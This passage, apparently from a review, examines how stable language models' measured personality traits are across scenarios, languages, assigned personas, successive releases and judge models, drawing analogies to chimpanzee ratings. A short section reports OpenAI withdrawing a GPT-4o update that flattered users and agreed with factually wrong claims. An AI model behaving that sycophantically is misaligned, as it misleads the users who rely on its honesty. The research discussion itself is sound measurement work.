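A fall of 20 points means that AutoGen's average answer to a conscientiousness question dropped by about 1.7 on the five-point scale, from roughly 4 to below 2.5. GPT-4o-mini on its own lost only about 2 points, so something in the framework must have caused the larger drop, though the study doesn't isolate which part. Personality scores measured on GPT-4o-mini could therefore be badly wrong for a product built with AutoGen.

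AutoGen's single-trial reliability in the scenarios was 0.91, the highest of any system Yu and colleagues list, although they call it unstable. It seems to have given similar low scores each time. In Uher and Asendorpf's terms, AutoGen was inconsistent across situations but stable over repeated trials.

The ordinary models' shifts were moderate only for places. For life events, GPT-OSS-120b's neuroticism rose almost as much as AutoGen's conscientiousness fell.

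### An invitation to change

The wording of the prompts probably produced part of these shifts. In the scenarios, the model was told to immerse itself fully in the situation and that the place and event might subtly influence its thoughts. It also saw its earlier trait scores and some of its earlier answers before retaking the test "under this new situation". The instructions encouraged change, while the old scores may have limited it. A control prompt with the same instructions and scores but a trivial event, such as buying a new lamp, would show how much the prompt itself changes the scores.

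A language model can't lose a spouse or a job, so its answers after a "divorce" show how it portrays a person in that position. A model whose neuroticism score rises by 12 points may be portraying that person reasonably, and it might describe itself exactly as before if the researchers asked about the model and didn't tell it to immerse itself in the situation.

Yu and colleagues' tables don't support their conclusion that models often react to life events ten times as strongly as people do. According to the text, Claude's neuroticism rises by more than 14 points after negative events, but the table of standardised changes shows a slight fall after a divorce (−0.10). The same table shows Gemini's extraversion falling by 18.5 standard deviations after a divorce. The divisor was presumably the very small spread between Gemini's own trials, whereas for people it is the spread between individuals.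 For example, a 9-point fall is 18 standard deviations if the standard deviation is 0.5 points, but 1.8 if it is 5 points.

The scenarios also changed how well GPT-OSS-120b did on reasoning tests. Yu and colleagues associate higher openness with better results and higher neuroticism with worse ones, but they also report that stressful scenarios tend to improve reasoning. Even a clear association would not show that a trait caused the change, because a description of a divorce could affect the results simply by distracting the model.

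### The same model in English and Chinese

Shao and colleagues found that nine language models gave similar answers when they repeated questionnaires in one language, but that their answers differed more between languages. The models tended to score higher on extraversion, social dominance and the moral weight of authority, loyalty and purity in Chinese, and higher on agreeableness, emotional stability, openness and fairness in English. GPT-5.4 changed least between the languages, while both Gemini models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2 changed more.

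Most models still kept much of their own profile across languages. Shao and colleagues trained a program to recognise nine models from their English answers, then tested it on their Chinese answers. It identified the right model up to 78% of the time, and up to 73% when trained on Chinese and tested on English. Guessing would be right 11% of the time.

These percentages are the best results from several programs and several ways of coding the answers, so they somewhat overstate how well the programs perform. Each test covered 45 sets of answers, five from each of nine models, and each model's five sets were nearly alike. A program that recognised seven models every time and the other two never would score 35 out of 45, or 78%. The evidence that models keep their identity across languages therefore comes from nine models, and the finding may not hold for all of them.

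The direction of the shifts is harder to interpret because translation could cause them. If the Chinese version of a statement is slightly milder than the English one, every model may agree with it more, raising the average score without any difference in the trait. Shifts that most models share are the most likely to come from translation. Shao and colleagues found that the differences were concentrated in a subset of the questions, which fits a translation effect, although the pattern also varied between models.

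Missing answers also make it harder to compare scores between languages. The models left 17.2% of questions unanswered in English and 9.5% in Chinese, while Kimi-K2 left 34.1% and 6.5%. Kimi-K2's English and Chinese scores for a trait may therefore come from quite different questions. Comparing only the questions that a model answered in both languages would remove this problem.

Shao and colleagues also gave the models a reworded version of the instructions. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini changed little, while other models changed more, especially on the questionnaire about moral values. But the researchers used the original instructions in April 2026 and the reworded ones in late June, and they acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the rewording from that of any change in the models on the providers' servers.

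### Question order and the correlations among traits

Average scores can stay stable while the correlations between answers change. Yuan (2026), in *The Dual Nature of LLM Persona*, had GPT-4o answer a 50-question Big Five questionnaire as an American and as a Chinese American, with the questions in different orders. Yuan then compared the trait scores with the correlations among the answers within each completed questionnaire, probably by how well each told the two characters apart.

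Shuffling the questions reduced the result for trait scores by 21%, and the result for correlations by 42% when the two characters answered in different orders. When both answered in the same order, the correlations recovered to 84%, compared with 76% for the trait scores. Yuan calls the trait scores robust and the correlations dependent on the "frame", meaning the order of the questions, not the kind of task. "More robust" would be a better description of the trait scores, since they still lost 21%.

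The way the correlations are calculated might explain some of this. One questionnaire gives a single score per trait, so any correlation between traits within it must be calculated from individual answers. One method is to pair the first extraversion answer with the first agreeableness answer, the second with the second, and so on, then correlate the ten pairs. With this method, changing the question order changes the pairs, so the correlation can change even if the model answers every question the same way. Using a shared order would restore the pairs and therefore the correlations.

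Whatever its cause, this result matters for structural stability, which depends on which questions go together. If the grouping depends on question order, a researcher who gives two versions of a model the questions in different orders could wrongly conclude that the structure of its personality has changed. Yuan studied one model and two similar characters, so the size of the effect in other models and characters is unknown.

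### What stability means under an assigned character

A system prompt can tell a model to be shy, rude or endlessly patient, and the model will usually answer a questionnaire accordingly. Calling such a model "stable" can mean that:

- it has the same default scores whenever no character is assigned;
- it responds in the same way each time it gets the same character;
- instructions can move its trait only so far;
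- it returns to its default after the character is removed.

A model can have any of these properties without the others. For example, a model that obeys every instruction perfectly would respond the same way each time but have no limit.

The neutral trials by Yu and colleagues and the repeated questionnaires by Shao and colleagues both measured whether models keep the same default trait scores, and most models did well over short periods. But the default depends on the instructions a model is given. GPT-4o-mini scored 44.7 on conscientiousness by itself, while AutoGen, running on the same model, scored 46 or more. Telling a model to be itself is also an instruction, and no prompt can show how a model would score outside any situation.

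Studies that assigned characters to models also measured how consistently a model plays the same character. In the ADHD simulations by Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, separate runs with the same persona differed little compared with runs with different personas. Consistency also depends on the character. Tosato and colleagues found that models gave steadier answers as a monk and more erratic ones as a person with schizophrenia. These tests used a fixed description of each character or a few variants of it, so they don't show whether a model plays "a shy person" and "someone who dislikes company" as the same character. That would depend partly on whether the two descriptions really mean the same thing.

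Yu and colleagues come closest to measuring the limit on how far instructions can move a trait. They gave GPT-4o-mini 243 characters, one for each combination of high, medium and low levels on the Big Five. The prompts aimed for scores of about 50, 30 and 10, although 10 is below the lowest score the questionnaire allows.

| Trait | High | Medium | Low | Gap between high and low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
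| Neuroticism | 55.1 | 34.0 | 13.5 | 41.6 |
| Extraversion | 52.5 | 34.9 | 20.9 | 31.7 |
| Conscientiousness | 55.1 | 38.6 | 26.5 | 28.6 |
| Agreeableness | 51.1 | 42.0 | 25.7 | 25.4 |
| Openness | 50.2 | 35.8 | 29.1 | 21.1 |

Instructions moved neuroticism scores across almost the whole 48-point range, but openness scores across less than half of it. Even when told to have low openness, the model still scored around 29. This may reflect a real limit on the trait, but it may also be because the questionnaire asks about things such as an interest in ideas, which a model trained to be helpful rarely denies.

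A single prompt template can't establish how far a score can be pushed, because a more forceful prompt might push it further. Finding the limit would mean trying many prompts and recording the most extreme score. More detailed prompts don't necessarily help, since *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) reports that increasingly elaborate character descriptions made models' behaviour less diverse. *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (2026) describes TRAIT, a test of about 8,000 questions, which showed that prompting has limited power to elicit undesirable traits such as psychopathy. The limit may also be tighter for behaviour than for questionnaires, since observers in the ADHD study gave the high persona much lower scores than it gave itself.

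An assigned character also seems to reduce the effect of the situation. In the divorce scenario, GPT-4o-mini's neuroticism score rose by 11.6 points without a character, 6.2 with low-neuroticism characters and 3.6 with medium-neuroticism characters, and fell by 2.7 with high-neuroticism characters. This is partly a ceiling effect, as a character that starts at 55 out of 60 has little room to rise. A ceiling can't explain the smaller rise for low-neuroticism characters, which started at 13.5, so the character description probably held the score down as well.

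A fixed version of a model returns to its default in a new conversation without the character or any stored notes, as it does after drift. It is uncertain whether it does so when a conversation continues after the system prompt has changed, because the model can still read everything it wrote in character.

Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, studied this case after a fault in an agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5. The software supplied Paul's description at the start of a session but left it out whenever the session resumed, although the earlier conversation stayed in the input. The agent began to refer to Paul as someone else. Fraile Navarro then reproduced the fault in test sessions:

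- With the description present on every turn, none of 20 sessions failed.
- Without it, 37 of 40 sessions failed after between one and 15 automated status checks. A single check was enough in all ten sessions that had only one.
- After a conversation with a person that was rich in details of the persona, none of 20 sessions lost it, even though the description was gone.
- Restoring the description brought Paul back in every session where Fraile Navarro tried it, including five in which the agent had already begun to treat Paul as someone else.

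Some agents seemed to recover when the user contradicted them, but when Fraile Navarro asked 18 of these who was speaking, only one answered as Paul. All 17 agents that had kept the description did so. The change can therefore go unnoticed in ordinary conversation.

The agents went back to calling themselves Claude, but this was not necessarily the model's default, because the system prompt still contained about 27,000 characters of the software's own instructions. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that in long dialogues a model can also drift towards its default with the description still in place.

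Fraile Navarro measured which identity the agent claimed, but an agent that calls itself Claude might still write with Paul's warmth or bluntness. No one has tested whether trait scores return to their earlier level after the character is removed. A suitable experiment would give the questionnaire before the character is assigned, while it is active, and after it is removed, all in the same conversation. It would also need a comparison group that has an equally long conversation without a character, because length alone can change the scores.

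## Trait scores across successive versions of a model

A change in scores caused by an update may last until the next update, unlike the effects of a conversation or an assigned character. To tell how much an update changed a model, a researcher needs to know how much one version's scores vary from day to day.

### Retests of early chatbots

Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić (2023), in *Personality testing of Large Language Models*, told seven models to pretend to be human and gave them the same questionnaires twice, five days apart. They tested GPT-3 in December 2022 and six others, including GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama 3, in June 2024. No developer updated a model between its two sessions, so the study measures test-retest reliability, not stability over months.

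Agreement between a model's two sets of answers, calculated for each trait, varied by model. Llama 3 reached at least fair agreement on 17 of 21 scales, GPT-4o on 16, GPT-3.5 on 14, GPT-4 on 6 and Gemini on 5. Two of the questionnaires, the BFI-2 and the HEXACO-100, measure conscientiousness, but they gave quite different results for the same models. The table shows ICC(3,1), the agreement between single sessions.

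| Model | Conscientiousness, BFI-2 | Conscientiousness, HEXACO-100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.87 | 0.24 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4 | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| Gemini | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Mixtral | 0.86 | 0.00 |

Some of the study's low values are misleading, because these coefficients compare questions within one model and, like keepers' agreement about similar animals, drop when the scores hardly vary. If a model answers four altruism questions with 5, 5, 5 and 5, and five days later with 5, 5, 5 and 4, the ICC is exactly 0 even though three of the four answers are identical. This may be why four of the seven models had an agreement of 0 on altruism, which has only four questions.

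In *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the 44-question Big Five Inventory, scored from 1 to 5, every two weeks from mid-September 2023 to late January 2024. During that time, OpenAI replaced version 0613 of the model with version 1106.

| Trait | Average over the period | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
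| Openness | 4.12 | 4.01 | 4.23 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.12 | 4.00 | 4.28 |
| Extraversion | 3.68 | 3.60 | 3.79 |
| Agreeableness | 4.20 | 4.11 | 4.37 |
| Neuroticism | 2.28 | 2.20 | 2.36 |

The widest gap, 0.28 for conscientiousness, is about 0.4 of the standard deviation of people's scores. Huang and colleagues compared each trait's highest and lowest scores with its average, and only the highest agreeableness score differed significantly. They conclude that the update made no difference, but they did not compare the two versions directly, and their test could miss a small shift. If agreeableness had risen by 0.1 at the update, halfway through the series, the average of each half would differ from the overall average by only 0.05.

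Any change was small compared with the effect of the prompt. Huang and colleagues varied the instructions, the wording, the language, and the labels and order of the answer options in 2,500 combinations, and the trait scores had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.4, which is more than the whole range over four months.

*Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023), by contrast, reported marked variability over time on every Big Five trait except neuroticism in repeated tests. It had few observations, including only five on a related measure of self-esteem. If each observation was a single run, random variation between runs could explain much of the difference.

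### A change that users noticed first

A questionnaire can detect changes only in the traits it covers. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too much. That month the website Know Your Meme already had a page about GPT-4o "glazing" its users, slang for praising them lavishly. OpenAI published a longer account in May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

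Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, cite the episode as a reason to measure models' personalities directly. It also helped determine which traits they measure. Their list includes "compliments the user's question or prompt" and "agrees with user even if factually incorrect", and for both they refer to OpenAI's account. They also mention a 2026 case in which OpenAI traced its models' habit of bringing up goblins, which no standard personality questionnaire covers, to flawed personality training. Their software can search for new differences between models, but their comparison of releases used a fixed list of traits.

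### Ten releases scored by one judge

Findeis and colleagues have since extended their study to models released in 2026. The extended study covers three ChatGPT models (GPT-5-Chat, GPT-5.1-Chat and GPT-5.3-Chat), four Claude models (Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.7) and three Gemini models (2.5 Pro, 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro). Each model answered the same 500 prompts from conversations on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers.

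The researchers paired every answer with one that the November 2024 version of GPT-4o (not the update that OpenAI withdrew) gave to the same prompt. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read each pair and decided which answer showed more of each of 40 traits, such as a friendly tone, humour or bold text. It could also choose both answers or neither.

The result is a strength score for each trait and model:

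strength = relevance × (2 × agreement − 1)

Relevance is the share of all pairs in which the judge picked one answer over the other. Agreement is the share of those picks that went to the new model. The formula simplifies to a difference between two shares:

strength = share of prompts where the judge picked the new model − share where it picked GPT-4o

If the judge calls the new model friendlier on 200 of the 500 prompts, GPT-4o friendlier on 100 and neither friendlier on the rest, relevance is 300/500, or 0.6, agreement is 200/300, or 0.67, and strength is 0.4 − 0.2, or 0.2. Strength runs from −1 to 1, and GPT-4o is always at 0.

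Strength measures how often two models differ, regardless of the size of the difference. A model that always writes one sentence more than GPT-4o scores 1 for verbosity, and so does a model that always writes three times as much. A large change can therefore barely affect a score near either end of the scale, while a small but consistent change can shift a score a lot.

The same judge scored every release, so a change of rater can't explain the differences between old and new models, as it might for the Texas chimpanzees. Findeis and colleagues also had a second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, score all the pairs. The table gives both judges' scores for "has a friendlier tone", with 95% confidence intervals for the main judge.

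| Release | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.26 (0.21 to 0.31) | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.1-Chat | −0.18 (−0.23 to −0.14) | −0.17 |
| GPT-5.3-Chat | 0.14 (0.08 to 0.19) | 0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | −0.17 (−0.21 to −0.13) | −0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.02 (−0.06 to 0.03) | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.09 (−0.13 to −0.04) | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.04) | 0.29 |
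| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.48 (0.41 to 0.53) | 0.35 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.10 (−0.14 to −0.05) | 0.05 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.04 (−0.01 to 0.09) | 0.24 |

ChatGPT became less friendly with GPT-5.1 and friendlier again with GPT-5.3. This dip is very unlikely to be noise, because the intervals are far apart and the dip appears in both judges' scores. Both judges also scored Gemini as less friendly after 2.5 Pro, but the fall was 0.58 with the main judge and 0.30 with the second.

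### Checking the average spread

To compare model families, Findeis and colleagues subtracted each trait's lowest strength among a family's releases from its highest, then averaged these differences over the 40 traits. The average difference was 0.26 for ChatGPT and 0.13 for both Claude and Gemini. They conclude that ChatGPT's personality has been less stable, even though its three releases were closer together in time than those of the other families.

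The gap between the highest and lowest scores can't be negative, so noise widens it on average. Many of the traits have a confidence interval of about ±0.05, which implies a standard error of about 0.026. With that error, the highest and lowest scores would differ by about 0.04 on average among three identical models, and by about 0.05 among four. The gap due to noise is probably smaller, since the models answered the same prompts and were compared with the same reference model, and some of their errors will be correlated. Noise therefore can't explain a gap of 0.13 between families.

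Spread also depends on the number of releases. If releases vary equally, four have an average spread about 22% larger than three. This makes Claude, the only family with four, look less stable. Its oldest release, Sonnet 3.7, was also unusual on many traits. The ChatGPT figure excludes GPT-4o because that model is older than all the others, and the exclusion lowers the figure.

Only the 0.26 and the two values of 0.13 in the first row are the researchers' own averages. The others were recalculated from the published strengths. The second row leaves out the eight traits that the researchers class as format, such as length, lists and bold text.

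| Judge and traits | ChatGPT (3 releases) | Claude (4 releases) | Claude (latest 3) | Gemini (3 releases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, all 40 traits | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without format | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, all 40 traits | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

ChatGPT has the largest spread in every row, but the size of its lead is much less certain. With the main judge, over 40% of ChatGPT's total spread comes from four traits: bold text, verbosity, concision and structured formatting. Verbosity and concision are close to opposites, so including both counts the same change twice. Most of that change came between GPT-5-Chat and GPT-5.1-Chat, which wrote much shorter and plainer answers. Without the format traits, ChatGPT's spread is about a quarter larger than Gemini's, rather than double.

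The tie between Claude and Gemini is not robust. Claude's trait scores varied less than Gemini's when Sonnet 3.7 was excluded, but more when all four releases were included and Claude Haiku 4.5 was the judge.

### What two judges make of the same answers

The judges disagree most seriously about politeness. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a score of 0.47 for being more polite than GPT-4o, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same answers −0.22. If a developer had used Gemini 2.5 Flash to score Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to score Gemini 3 Pro, politeness would appear to fall by 0.89, from 0.47 to −0.42. When one judge scored both versions, the fall was 0.65 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.20 with Claude Haiku 4.5. Comparing versions therefore requires rescoring the older version's answers whenever the judge changes.

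People also find politeness hard to judge. Two of the researchers rated 101 pairs of answers on ten traits without seeing the judge's choices. They agreed hardly more than chance on whether politeness was relevant to a pair (a kappa of 0.09, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Across the ten traits, the main judge and the human raters chose the same answer 88% of the time when both thought a trait was relevant.

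A judge might favour models from its own family. Findeis and colleagues tested this using the ChatGPT models, which were related to neither judge, as a baseline. Relative to them, switching from the Gemini judge to the Claude judge lowered the Gemini models' scores by 0.025 on average and raised the Claude models' by 0.016. Both changes fit favouritism, but they are tiny. Shifts on single traits were much larger, up to 0.54, and went in both directions. The researchers can't tell whether these shifts come from favouritism or from the two judges interpreting a trait differently.

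The judges mostly agreed on which models had more of a trait. For the typical trait, their two rankings of the ten models had a correlation of 0.83, compared with a ceiling of 0.93 from resampling the same judge's results. Claims that one release is friendlier than another are therefore safer than claims about how much friendlier it is.

### A version or a family

A version of a language model can't mature the way the chimpanzees at Bastrop may have. If its scores change months later, the cause must be sampling, the settings, the surrounding software or a replacement that the provider did not announce. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) lists such unannounced updates among the common reasons that studies can't be repeated.

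*From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) specifies that test-retest reliability requires testing "the same entity" again. Huang and colleagues used the term "test-retest reliability" for their whole series of GPT-3.5 Turbo results. It fits their repeated tests of version 0613, but not their comparison of 0613 with 1106, which are different models that share a name. If the two models' scores match, the developer has reproduced a profile in a second model, which is different from one model keeping its profile over time.

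Models in a family such as Claude or Gemini resemble each other because the same company trained them, often with similar data and methods, much as a chimpanzee may resemble its mother. The comparison with animals is limited because developers decide which models belong to a family. The four Claude releases in *Feedback Forensics* are three Sonnet models and one Opus, which belongs to a separate product line, so part of the change in scores between them may reflect a difference between product lines.

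One name can refer to two models at once. Around the time Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, Chatbot Arena was testing an experimental version of it. Findeis and colleagues compared the two using the experimental version's published answers. Relative to the public version, the experimental one scored 0.97 for verbosity, 0.95 for enthusiasm and 0.92 for friendliness. Anyone who treated the two as one model would have found a large personality change within days.

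Releases in one family don't necessarily move in a steady direction either. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers in 96 categories, such as a language or a dance, and scored how far the answers departed from the consensus. Claude models' scores fell from 2.29 for Claude 3 Haiku to 1.00 for Opus 4.5, so their answers became more conventional. Some later releases scored higher again, with 1.67 for Opus 5 and 1.98 for Sonnet 5.5, while Sonnet 5 stayed at 1.19 and Opus 5.5 at 1.35. DeepSeek's scores rose from 1.61 for one V3 version to 3.23 for V3.2, then fell to 1.81 and 1.89 for its V4 models. By contrast, in the tests by Mikaelson and colleagues, OpenAI's models moved fairly steadily towards the average value of a gamble, which can be calculated.

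Models in a family often differ in size as well as age, which complicates these comparisons. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing three Llama releases with 70 billion parameters each. It tested how well simulated survey respondents matched real ones on 14 pairs of measures. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 each got the sign right for 13 pairs, while the newest, Llama 3.3, got it right for 10. With only 14 pairs the exact ranking is uncertain, but the result does not support assuming that a newer release will behave like the previous one with improvements.

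Rating a model family can still be useful to people who use whichever version of a product the company currently offers. Gemini's use of bold and italic text looks like a family trait, since its three releases scored 0.71, 0.65 and 0.68 with the main judge and nearly the same with the second. ChatGPT's releases scored 0.69, −0.50 and −0.43, so the first release's formatting would have been a poor guide to the next. A lasting family trait is probably better evidence about a company's training methods than about any one model.

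### Rank order with three families

Rank-order stability is hard to show with only three model families. These have six possible orders, so the newer releases would keep the older releases' order by chance one time in six. The rank correlation is no more informative, since with three families it can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. Four families have 24 possible orders, which lowers the chance to about 4%, so four is the minimum for an unchanged order to pass the usual 5% threshold.

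*Feedback Forensics* has enough data to check whether model families keep the same order on each trait between their oldest and newest releases in the study. (The oldest ChatGPT release is GPT-5-Chat.) On 25 of the 40 traits, the main judge's scores have no ties at either point. Chance alone would preserve the order on about four of these traits, but it stayed the same on only two, empathy and complimenting the user. The families' scores for complimenting the user were almost equal in the newest releases.

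This is not strong evidence that families have no lasting differences. Gemini stayed highest on 16 of the 25 traits, while ChatGPT and Claude changed places below it. ChatGPT's answers became shorter and plainer, while Claude's became longer and more heavily formatted than Sonnet 3.7's. Both changes affected other traits. A short answer, for instance, usually has fewer examples. So the 25 traits amount to far fewer than 25 independent tests, perhaps only two or three. The releases also came out at different times, so the two points are only roughly equivalent to waves.

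### The average across the field

Across the field as a whole, the clearest change in mean level is in flattery. On "compliments the user's question or prompt", the oldest releases of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude scored 0.55, 0.20 and −0.07, an average of 0.23. The newest scored 0.03, 0.00 and −0.01, an average of 0.01. With the second judge, the average fell from 0.22 to 0.04. The three companies' models have converged on roughly the level of the November 2024 GPT-4o. Developers may have reacted to complaints about sycophancy, though the scores can't show why this happened.

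An average over three companies covers little of the field, but pooling models from more developers could create a false trend. If the developers whose models give conventional answers release more models in later years, the average will become more conventional even if no developer's models change. *The One-Word Census* therefore tests for trends within each developer's models. Animal studies have the same problem when the animals alive at a second wave differ from those that died after the first.

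*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) pools models from across the field and correlates their traits with their release dates. It scores traits from what models do while working on tasks. Only planfulness, which is how consistently a model states a plan at each step, both increased with release date and was associated with better results. This pattern could come from changes within model families or from newer developers whose models are more methodical. Models' answers to a Big Five questionnaire were largely unrelated to their observed behaviour. Steady questionnaire scores across an update, like those of GPT-3.5 Turbo, are therefore weak evidence that the new version behaves like the old one.

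## How to separate a changed trait from a changed measurement

When a subject's score changes, something besides the subject has usually changed too. The studies of chimpanzees and language models leave open different explanations besides a changed trait, and a specific check could detect each one.

| Case | What differed besides the subject | False result it can produce | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
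| Texas chimpanzees | Most of the raters | A rise or fall across the colony | Compare the scores that returning raters gave at each wave |
| Zoo chimpanzees | The instrument | A lost rank order | Use both instruments at the same wave |
| Gombe chimpanzees | The years that raters were remembering | Stability over decades | Ask for separate ratings of dated periods |
| Questionnaires in PERSIST | The order of the questions | Variation in an unchanged model | Give every version many random orders |
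| Models in imagined places or agent frameworks | The setting | A different personality | Test both versions in the same settings |
| Releases scored by different judges | The judge model | A more or less polite release | Have one judge score both releases |

Most of these six measurement problems can make an unchanged subject look different, though ratings from memory can make a changed subject look stable. Repeating a test under identical conditions is the easiest check on a language model, but it would not reveal any of these problems.

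A fuller method has four steps:

1. Estimate the error from every source that could differ between the assessments.
2. Check that the questions still measure the same trait in the same way.
3. Have the new raters or the new judge score the old material.
4. Decide, before seeing the results, how small a difference counts as no change.

A third assessment helps further, because it can show whether a change lasts.

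### Where the variation comes from

The usual reliability figures each cover one source of error. Test-retest reliability covers the occasion, inter-rater reliability covers the raters, and internal consistency covers the questions. Generalizability theory, which Shavelson (1991), in *Generalizability Theory and Military Performance Measurements*, explains for tests of job performance, estimates them together. It treats each score as a sum:

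score = overall average + subject + occasion + rater + item + interactions + error

An item can be a question, an adjective or the wording of a prompt. An interaction, such as one keeper's fondness for one chimpanzee, is a part of the score that depends on a combination of factors.

| Source | In ratings of chimpanzees | In scores of language models |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | One animal is more sociable than another at every wave | One version is more sociable than another in every test |
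| Occasion | All the animals score higher at the second wave | All the versions score higher in one month |
| Rater | One keeper gives every animal higher scores | One judge gives every version higher scores |
| Item | Every animal scores high on one adjective | One wording gets higher answers from every version |
| Subject × occasion | One animal rises while the others stay level | One product changes after an unannounced update |
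| Subject × rater | One keeper underrates one animal | One judge favours one version's style |
| Subject × item | One animal is playful but otherwise unsociable | One version reacts unusually to one wording |

A real change shared by the whole group appears as an occasion effect, and a real change in one subject appears as a subject × occasion interaction. The other sources of variation are differences between subjects or features of the measurement. Researchers can separate these sources only if they vary independently. If all the raters at the second wave are new, researchers cannot calculate whether a lower average reflects stricter rating or a real change. Even a few raters who take part in both waves make an estimate possible.

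The sizes of the variance components show whether adding raters or repeating assessments would improve reliability more. *Examining rater and occasion influences in observational assessments* analyzed ratings of 299 students in clinical training, with three raters per student and two assessments by each rater. Lasting differences between students accounted for 23% of the variation, differences between raters of the same student for 59%, and differences between one rater's two assessments for 18%. The reliability of a single assessment, calculated from the published components, is 0.24. Ten assessments by the same rater would raise it only to 0.29, but one assessment by each of ten raters would raise it to 0.76.

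The same problem affects judge models. *CyclicJudge* (2026) found that judges' offsets (their general leniency or severity) made up over 94% of the variance in benchmark scores at the default settings. Differences between test scenarios caused more variation in single scores, but they average out over many scenarios, while one judge's offset stays the same.

When one judge scores both versions, any constant offset in its scores cancels out, but a preference for one version's style does not. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) therefore includes a separate term for the combination of system and judge. Adding judges can shrink that term, but adding test items can't. The study also ran everything three times, because a single run can't separate random variation from the combined effect of system, item and judge.

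### Error that repeated runs do not show

For a language model, prompt wording often causes more error than random sampling. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) estimates the two separately, using ten seeds for random sampling and 30 prompt variants at temperature 0. When a model gives fewer than two valid answers because of refusals, the study records the spread between seeds as undefined, since a model that refused every time would otherwise appear perfectly stable.

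Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, compared the effect of wording with the effect of the persona a model was given. They gave 13 small open models (0.6 to 14 billion parameters) five personas, and tested five equivalent versions each of the persona description, the task instruction, the question and the labels on the answer options (1 to 5 or A to E, for example). They wrote the persona versions themselves and adapted the others from earlier research, including paraphrased questions from PERSIST. The models answered the Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad under every combination.

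Switching between two equivalent prompts typically moved the answers by half a step to a full step on the five-point scale. In most models, changing the instruction or the answer labels moved the answers more than rewording the persona or the question did. On many questions, these supposedly irrelevant changes explained more of the variation in answers than the choice of persona did.

The problem may be less severe for larger models, because the personas had more effect on them. The personas were general descriptions of people, so some may have implied little about traits such as neuroticism. But two successive versions of a model may differ less than two personas do, in which case error from the prompt matters even more. Using the same prompt for both versions doesn't solve this because the prompt, like a fixed question order, can affect each version differently.

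A large number of runs can make a measurement look more precise than it is. Lin warns against treating 1,000 answers from one model as if they came from 1,000 independent participants, which makes confidence intervals far too narrow. Runs can also look too consistent because some research pipelines store a model's reply and return it whenever the same request is repeated, so a hundred "runs" may be a hundred copies of one answer.

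Figueredo, Cox and Rhine (1995), in *A Generalizability Analysis of Subjective Personality Assessments*, applied the method to very small groups: 13 stumptail macaques, rated at various times over eight years, and five zebra finches, rated in 1992. They report traits that were stable across years in both species, but only the macaque ratings cover several years. More raters and adjectives reduce the noise in each animal's score, but the estimate of how much macaques differ from one another still rests on only 13 animals.

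### Whether the questions still measure the same trait

A trait score can change because the questions have started to work differently. Measurement invariance is the condition that they have not, and it has three main levels:

- Configural invariance means that the same questions belong to the same trait at both assessments.
- Metric invariance means that a given rise in the trait changes the answer to each question by the same amount at both assessments.
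- Scalar invariance means that subjects with the same level of the trait give the same average answer to each question at both assessments.

Correlations between waves require the first two levels, and comparisons of averages require all three. For answers on a short scale, such as 1 to 5, researchers usually test thresholds instead of averages. A threshold is the trait level at which a respondent moves from one answer to the next, such as from 4 to 5.

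Suppose a language model's extraversion score, the average of its answers to nine questions, rises by 0.3 after an update. If all nine answers rose by about 0.3, the model may well have become more extraverted. If eight stayed the same and "Is talkative" rose by 2.7, the average would rise by the same 0.3, but the update probably changed how the model answers that one question.

In the 2026 workflow, Lin gives two different answers on whether comparing model versions requires a test of invariance. In the main text, Lin treats the comparison as a matter of reliability and stability, but writes in a table note that invariance may need to be established before a difference counts as a difference in the trait. Requiring invariance is safer for a claim that a personality has changed. A developer who only wants to know whether the questionnaire gives the same result as before could check reliability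 and stability alone.

Formal tests need many subjects with real differences between them. Fifty chimpanzees are too few for a questionnaire with 40 adjectives. Fifty runs of one model version differ only by chance, so the correlations between their ratings reflect the errors rather than the structure of the trait.

Questions worded in opposite directions provide a simpler check. A more neurotic respondent should agree more with "worries a lot" and less with "is relaxed", while one who simply agrees with everything will score high on both. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* compared 56 models' average answers to 33 neuroticism questions with their answers to 27 reversed ones. The same test can compare two versions of a model. If version B agrees more than version A with both kinds of question, it has become more inclined to agree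 with questionnaire items, whether or not its neuroticism has changed.

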